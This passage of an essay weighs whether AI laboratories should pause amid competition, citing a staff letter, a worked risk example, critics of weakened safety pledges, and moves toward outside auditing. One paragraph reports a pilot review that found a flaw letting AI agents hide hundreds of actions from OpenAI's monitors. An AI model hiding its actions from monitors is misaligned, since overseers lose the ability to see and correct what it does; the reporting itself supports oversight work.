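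In July more than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for that kind of coordination. As with the petition at Google in 2018, each person took less risk because so many others signed. Anthropic's employees were also asking for something their employer supported. The letter is good evidence that the signatories are worried, but we can infer little from it about what they would give up.

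An invented example shows what the argument from futility depends on. Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful laboratory is first and 15% if its rival is, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful laboratory pauses and its chance of being first falls to 20%, the overall risk rises to at least 12% (0.8 × 15%), however safe its own system becomes.

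If both laboratories are instead equally careful, with a 10% risk each, and pausing would let one of them halve its own risk, the overall risk falls from 10% to 9% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%), even though the other laboratory never slows down. A pause raises the overall risk in the first case because the rival is much more dangerous. Every laboratory has a reason to believe this about its rivals, but they can't all be right, and those that are wrong are making a mistake psychologists would call overplacement.

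Critics reply that the companies help to create the race they complain about. The Future of Life Institute warned that when leading laboratories weaken their promises, they pressure others to lower their standards. Its reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accused companies of retreating from their commitment to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

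The critics are right that competition cannot excuse everything, since a laboratory gains nothing by mistakenly leaving a test environment connected to the internet, whatever its rivals do. Competition may still explain such mistakes, because Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Even while announcing a pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

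OpenAI's pauses also suggest that a company can stop alone for a few weeks without falling far behind. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on one capability index and was three points behind on another. But Anthropic had also paused some work, so the comparison doesn't show how OpenAI would have fared against a rival that never slowed down. A halt of six months or a year could set a laboratory back much further, and none has tried one.

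Since October the companies have moved some way towards outside supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company in September to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same. OpenAI has since announced a version of this, which Zvi calls "somewhat embedded". In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

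Governments may soon leave the companies less choice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills proposed in Congress would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before every release of an advanced model. If that bill became law, an American laboratory could no longer argue that a less careful domestic rival would release first, though it could still point to competitors in China.
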